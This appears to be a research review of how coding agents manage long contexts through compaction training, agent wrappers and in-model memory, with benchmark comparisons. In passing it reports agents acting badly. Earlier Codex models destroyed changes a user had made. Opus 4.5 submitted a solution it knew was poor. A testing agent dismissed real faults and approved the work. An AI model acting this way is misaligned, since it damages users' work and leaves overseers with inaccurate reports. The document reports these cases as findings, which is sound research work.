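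The announcement doesn't explain how the training worked and gives no comparison that isolates its effect. The new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and its predecessor 73.7%, but the new model ran at higher reasoning effort, and every test had compaction switched on. Working for 24 hours is also stronger evidence of persistence than of coherence.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a related kind of training in more detail. Earlier Codex models tended to take destructive actions when they encountered changes made by the user. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model was working, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This trains the model to accept that the project has changed since it last looked, even though a summary of its own work would not include those changes. OpenAI's July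 2026 account of its ARC-AGI-3 results suggests that it still trains its models with summarised conversations.

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, gives a fuller account of how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model Composer. The procedure is nearly the same as CompactionRL. When the context reaches a fixed length, the program prompts Composer for a summary. Composer reasons about what to keep, writes the summary, then continues from it with its plan and remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token in the chain.

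Cassano and Rush compare Composer's trained summarising with a carefully tuned summarising prompt. The tuned prompt is thousands of tokens long and produces summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt is little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. They report that training halves the "error from compaction" while using a fifth of the tokens, with summaries triggered at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

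They don't define that error, but it is probably the drop in score compared with a run that never has to summarise. If so, a score that would have fallen from 60% to 50%, for example, would fall only to 55%. The test was CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark, so outsiders can't check the result. The comparison may also favour the trained method. If Composer wrote the summaries for both methods, it had been trained extensively with the short prompt and perhaps never with the long one.

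For example, Cassano and Rush reproduce a summary that an early version of Composer wrote while adapting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. It compresses more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. It lists what the agent built, the errors it fixed and the file paths, and notes that the game still hadn't produced an image. The agent solved the task after 170 turns. The summary that led the GLM agent to pursue an old database error lacked such a note about what wasn't working.

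Li, Hou and colleagues state that CompactionRL is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. In all three published procedures, the program controls when to summarise, and the model learns only what to write and how to continue. Training affected summary length differently in each. CompactionRL's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, whereas Composer learned to write short ones. RECAP's were shorter than those of the task-reward baseline on search questions (709 tokens compared with 1,146) and slightly longer on software tasks (1,003 compared with 966). The best length probably depends on how easily the agent can look things up again. A search agent can reopen a document, but a coding agent whose summary omits why an earlier fix failed may have to try that fix again to find out.

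## Does better training make wrappers unnecessary?

A model still relies on an outside program, or wrapper, after training like CompactionRL's or Cursor's. Researchers can test how much it needs the wrapper by running the same model in a simple wrapper and an elaborate one, or by running a newer model in the same wrapper.

### The same model in different wrappers

In February, METR (2026) compared general-purpose wrappers with the coding agents that AI companies sell. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop of action and result, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps to-do lists and can start helper agents. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if neither were better. METR also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, which is a fairly simple loop, and in Triframe, which uses several model calls to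 propose each action and others to rate the proposals. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples. This favors Triframe, the more elaborate program, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Claude Code, the elaborate wrapper, may have hurt Opus 4.5's performance in one run. The model made a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step. It submitted the solution anyway, and METR suggests that it did so because it was reluctant to untick items on its list.

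Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most comparisons of this kind run each combination once, although scores can vary by several points between identical runs. They ran seven models in three wrappers and repeated many of the runs. One wrapper, mini-SWE-agent, is close to a plain loop. It gives the model a command line and stops if the history overflows the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add more tools, long instructions and compaction. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on the easier 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two figures where a combination was run twice.

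| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a plausible range of about one point either way. Switching wrappers typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest bugs, and so did rerunning the same wrapper.

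Some pairings of model and wrapper did matter. Qwen3.8-27B lost 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that has hit the output limit. On the hardest bugs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A company that tested its wrapper on only one of these models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Since mini-SWE-agent stops when its history overflows the context window and still did as well as Claude Code, most of these bugs can presumably be fixed within one window. The result suggests that current models need little help from a wrapper on such tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about longer ones.

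*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the context window to between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and varied the parts of a wrapper separately. Context management helped most in the smallest windows, mainly because a run without it ends as soon as the window overflows. A written plan helped weaker models fix more bugs, because it kept them going long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models scored about the same with or without a plan, though having one saved money by cutting repeated checks.

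This is fairly good evidence that a stronger model can do without a part that a weaker one needs. However, three of the four models were different sizes of Nemotron-3 rather than successive generations, so the study doesn't show what a few more months of training would do.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Anthropic has described how it changed its wrapper over three models. The first version, described in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent split a detailed specification into tasks, and another did them one at a time. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't prevent this, so the wrapper regularly cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with handover notes.

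*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes the next two versions, which build a whole application from a request of a few sentences.

| Part of the wrapper | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh windows with handover notes | Yes | Dropped | No |
| Compaction | Not enough by itself | Yes | Yes |
| One feature at a time | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
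| Planner that expands a short request | No, the user wrote the specification | Yes | Yes |
| Separate agent that tests the application | No | After each feature | After the whole build |

Opus 4.5 had largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" by then. With Opus 4.6, the builder worked for more than two hours without anyone dividing the job into features. The planner stayed because the model attempted much less without it, and the tester stayed because it still found serious gaps. In a music program Opus 4.6 built, for example, the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

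Rajasekaran also compared Opus 4.5 with and without the wrapper by requesting a program for making video games. The model working alone produced an application in which the game ignored the player's input, while the game made with the wrapper was playable. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a commentary on the post, the run without the wrapper took 20 minutes and $9, and the run with it took 6 hours and $200. A single agent with $200 to spend on testing and repairs might also have fixed the controls, but nobody ran that comparison.

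The evidence about generations has a similar weakness. Rajasekaran judged the applications by using them, and his examples for the two Opus models are different programs, so he reports no score for the same task with and without each part of the wrapper. He first cut many parts at once, which made the results worse and left him unable to tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed them one at a time. That makes his account more useful than a before-and-after comparison of two complete wrappers, but it is still one company's experience with one family of models.

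### When the model decides what to compact

A wrapper that summarises at a fixed threshold does so whether the agent has just finished a job or is halfway through one. The model might be able to distinguish the two cases, which is a reason to let it choose when to summarise.

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), which NVIDIA published in November, compared the two arrangements. In the usual one, the program waited until the context was 80% full and then had the model summarise everything except the initial instructions and the last ten events. In the other, the model could replace any stretch of its history with its own summary. The program archived the originals, and the model could retrieve them by number.

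The main test had 90 questions about US government finances, which the agent answered by searching a large collection of documents. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the program decided and 56% when the model did. On the same test, Kimi K3 improved only from 41% to 43%, though it read 41% fewer tokens.

GPT-6.1 Sol began with about half of Kimi's score, and part of its large gain may have come from the fixed rule suiting it badly. Ten recent events can include several long documents, which would leave little room for anything else in a 32,000-token window. A better rule might have closed some of the gap. The benefit shrank as the budget grew, and on a second test, made up of machine-learning competitions, it was small even with a small budget.

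The models also used the tool very differently:

| Model | Tasks in which it compacted | Typical reduction in context | Compactions after which it reopened archived material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42–53% | 3.7 times | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 42–53% | 2.1 times | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42–53% | 1.8 times | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 1.5 times | 14% |

(The first column gives one range for three models because Devoto and colleagues report them together.)

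At a 64,000-token budget, Opus 5.5 usually responded to a warning about space by giving its answer and stopping. That looks a lot like the habit Anthropic had stopped seeing in Opus 4.5. A part of a wrapper that a developer removes as unnecessary may become useful again with a later model, a smaller context window or different instructions.

The instructions made a large difference. Devoto and colleagues had told the models not to consider compacting until the context was 85% full. Without that instruction and with a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi first compacted at 29% instead of about 84%, and Opus, which had almost never compacted, did so regularly from about 16%. At that budget and above, Kimi and DeepSeek discarded material while they still had plenty of room, and they scored about 8 points lower than under the program's fixed rule.

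Even in the model-driven version, a program outside the model counted the tokens, displayed how full the context was, issued the warnings and kept the archive. If a request still exceeded the budget, the program deleted the oldest events and tried again. The model had taken over one important decision, but it would have had trouble making it without the program's information about how full the context was.

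A month earlier, *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) had reported much better results from Opus 5.5. The seven models tested had two tools for shortening the context and one paragraph of advice, which recommended compacting after finishing a substantial piece of work. They worked through sessions of 101 to 115 turns that mixed programming exercises with linked scientific problems. Opus compacted three or four times per session, always between tasks. Its success rate matched that of Claude Code with a 200,000-token window, at 34% lower cost. The advice probably explains much of the difference from NVIDIA's result, since Opus also compacted there once the instruction to wait was removed.

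Other models did less well. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never wrote a summary, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in only one session out of three. GPT-6.1 Sol compacted often but wrote such long summaries that a 212-turn session cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 in Codex.

Busch and colleagues also ran the models with a million-token window and no context management. The context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, and the models still recalled almost every fact planted earlier. At this length, compaction mostly saved money. Removing it barely changed most models' scores, although Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did somewhat better with compaction on a harder set of tasks.

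The models also followed standing rules in nearly every reply, whereas Busch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such rules survived compaction only about 17% of the time. But their example of a rule is to end every reply with a certain code, so each reply that obeys it leaves a reminder in the context. A rule such as "never edit `payments.py`" leaves no reminders, which makes it much easier to lose.

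### Memory inside the model

Compaction keeps the memory in text, whether the wrapper or the model decides what to cut. Researchers have also tried storing it in the model's weights, or in the intermediate results that the model passes from one stretch of text to the next.

In test-time training, the model keeps learning while it reads. It takes the text in segments, and after segment $x_i$ the software changes some of the weights $W$ to make that segment easier to predict. In its simplest form, the update is

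$$W_{i+1} = W_i - \eta\, \nabla_W L(W_i;\, x_i)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary next-token loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The software can then discard the segment. The time needed to produce a token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the history. *The Memory Problem*, an essay on long-context research, reports that NVIDIA's version from January 2026 was 35 times as fast as full attention on two million tokens.

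That measures speed and doesn't show how many details survive. A fixed number of weights has to store a history of any length, so the model must lose some exact wording. Each user also needs a separate set of changed weights, which makes it harder for a company to serve thousands of people with one copy of the model.

InfiniteICL, which three researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong proposed in April 2025, has the model study the text more deliberately. If the text is the first twenty chapters of a novel, the procedure would go roughly like this:

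1. The model writes questions and answers about each part, such as "Who has the cellar key? Ben."
2. A selection step keeps the most useful pairs.
3. The software fine-tunes a small set of added weights on those pairs, and drops the chapters from the context window.

According to the essay, InfiniteICL cut the context by 90% and did as well as or better than a model that read everything. On tasks of up to two million tokens, it outperformed full-context methods while keeping only 0.4% of the input, or about 8,000 tokens. Its main drawback is that it damages what the model already knew. In a later comparison at 16-fold compression, the model lost some of its general abilities, and a rival method that stores the text as a few special tokens, without changing the weights, preserved more detail.

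In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty invented facts, later facts displaced many of the earlier ones, which is another reason for caution. A story is harder still because its facts change, so when Ben passes the key to Clara, the software has to overwrite the old answer through training without disturbing everything else it has stored about Ben.

The third approach leaves the weights fixed during use and changes how the model processes text. For every token, a transformer stores intermediate results called keys and values, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens. Storing them all for a long text takes a lot of memory. Many programs save memory by giving the model access to only part of this store, although it had access to all of it in training.

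Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs*, train the model under the same restriction that it will work under. It reads one segment at a time and receives two things from the past. One is a fixed-length tail of keys and values from the previous segment. The other is a fixed number of older ones, which a search selects from a pool because they resemble the end of the previous segment. If a segment has $S$ tokens, the tail $M$ and the retrieved material $R$, each token can attend to an average of about

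$$S + \alpha M + \beta(1-\alpha)R$$

earlier positions. Here $\alpha$ is the share of attention units that use the tail, and $\beta$ is the share of layers that use the retrieved material. The length of the whole text doesn't appear in the formula.

The experiment directly tested whether a model has to be trained the way it will be used. On LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 24.17 after training in segments. A version trained with full attention scored 11.91 when it had to work in segments. At 128,000 tokens, reading in segments needed about a sixth as much memory as full attention during the first pass over the text.

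With full attention in both training and use, the original model scored 23.38, slightly less than the segmented one. But Shang and colleagues gave their own model extra fine-tuning and left the original as it was, which may account for the difference. The segmented model did worse on some kinds of task, such as summarisation, where it scored 8.70, compared with 11.35 for full attention.

The main drawback is that the model can't use an old detail unless the search finds it. If the last segment was about the weather, the search is unlikely to fetch the sentence about the key. The pool also grows without limit, though only about a sixteenth as fast as a full store, because it keeps old keys and values for only half of the attention units in 4 of the 32 layers.

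### Are wrappers a temporary fix?

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a wrapper rests on an assumption about something the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date, as the one behind the resets did. Developers tend to add parts more readily than they remove them. Liu and Han cite a study that ran the same model with 35 consecutive releases of one wrapper. The model's score didn't significantly improve, but its token use nearly doubled.

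Better training can't remove every reason to use a wrapper. Suppose a memory has room for ten yes-or-no facts and a story establishes eleven. There are 2,048 possible combinations of facts but only 1,024 possible states of the memory, so at least two different stories must leave it in the same state. Those stories differ on at least one fact, and a model that has only this memory can't answer a later question about that fact correctly for both.

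*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) treats context windows, summaries and model weights as involving the same decision about what to keep within a limited budget. Training can improve that decision, so that a model keeps a detail about a key and drops one about the weather, but it can't reveal which details the user will ask about next month.

How much the context window's limit matters depends on the job. A novel of 128,000 tokens fits easily in a million-token window, and the sessions that Busch and colleagues ran without compaction fitted too. But it affects an assistant that works for the same company for a year.

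An outside record gets around the limit in practice because disk space is cheap. Anthropic's Managed Agents service writes every event to a permanent log, and the model can request any part of it. Its engineers chose this design because it is hard to predict what later work will need, and permanently discarding something can cause a failure. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, models rarely used a tool for recovering old material, and having it didn't improve their accuracy.

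People can also read a record and correct it. If it wrongly lists Anna as having the key, an editor can change the entry to Ben and know that the next scene will start from the right fact. Editors have no comparably simple way to find that fact in a model's weights.

Some outside checks don't depend on the model's memory. A program can calculate a bank balance exactly, or make `payments.py` read-only so that the agent can't change it even if it forgets the instruction. Anthropic similarly keeps passwords out of the environment that runs the code Claude writes, rather than relying on Claude not to reveal them. A better model is less likely to make a mistake, but most companies would still want the read-only restriction for a payment system. When each step has a single right answer, a program can also improve reliability by asking the model several times and taking a vote, as MAKER did.

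These advantages are smaller when the checker is another language model. Anthropic's tester at first found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to rewrite its instructions several times before he found its judgement reasonable. He considered the tester an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, but it still helped on the harder parts of a build. He expects wrappers to remain useful as models improve, but for more ambitious tasks.

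Training can make a particular wrapper more necessary. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on the records of one wrapper lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the original models' scores varied far less between wrappers. GLM-4.5-Air likewise lost most of the benefit of CompactionRL when compaction was switched off.
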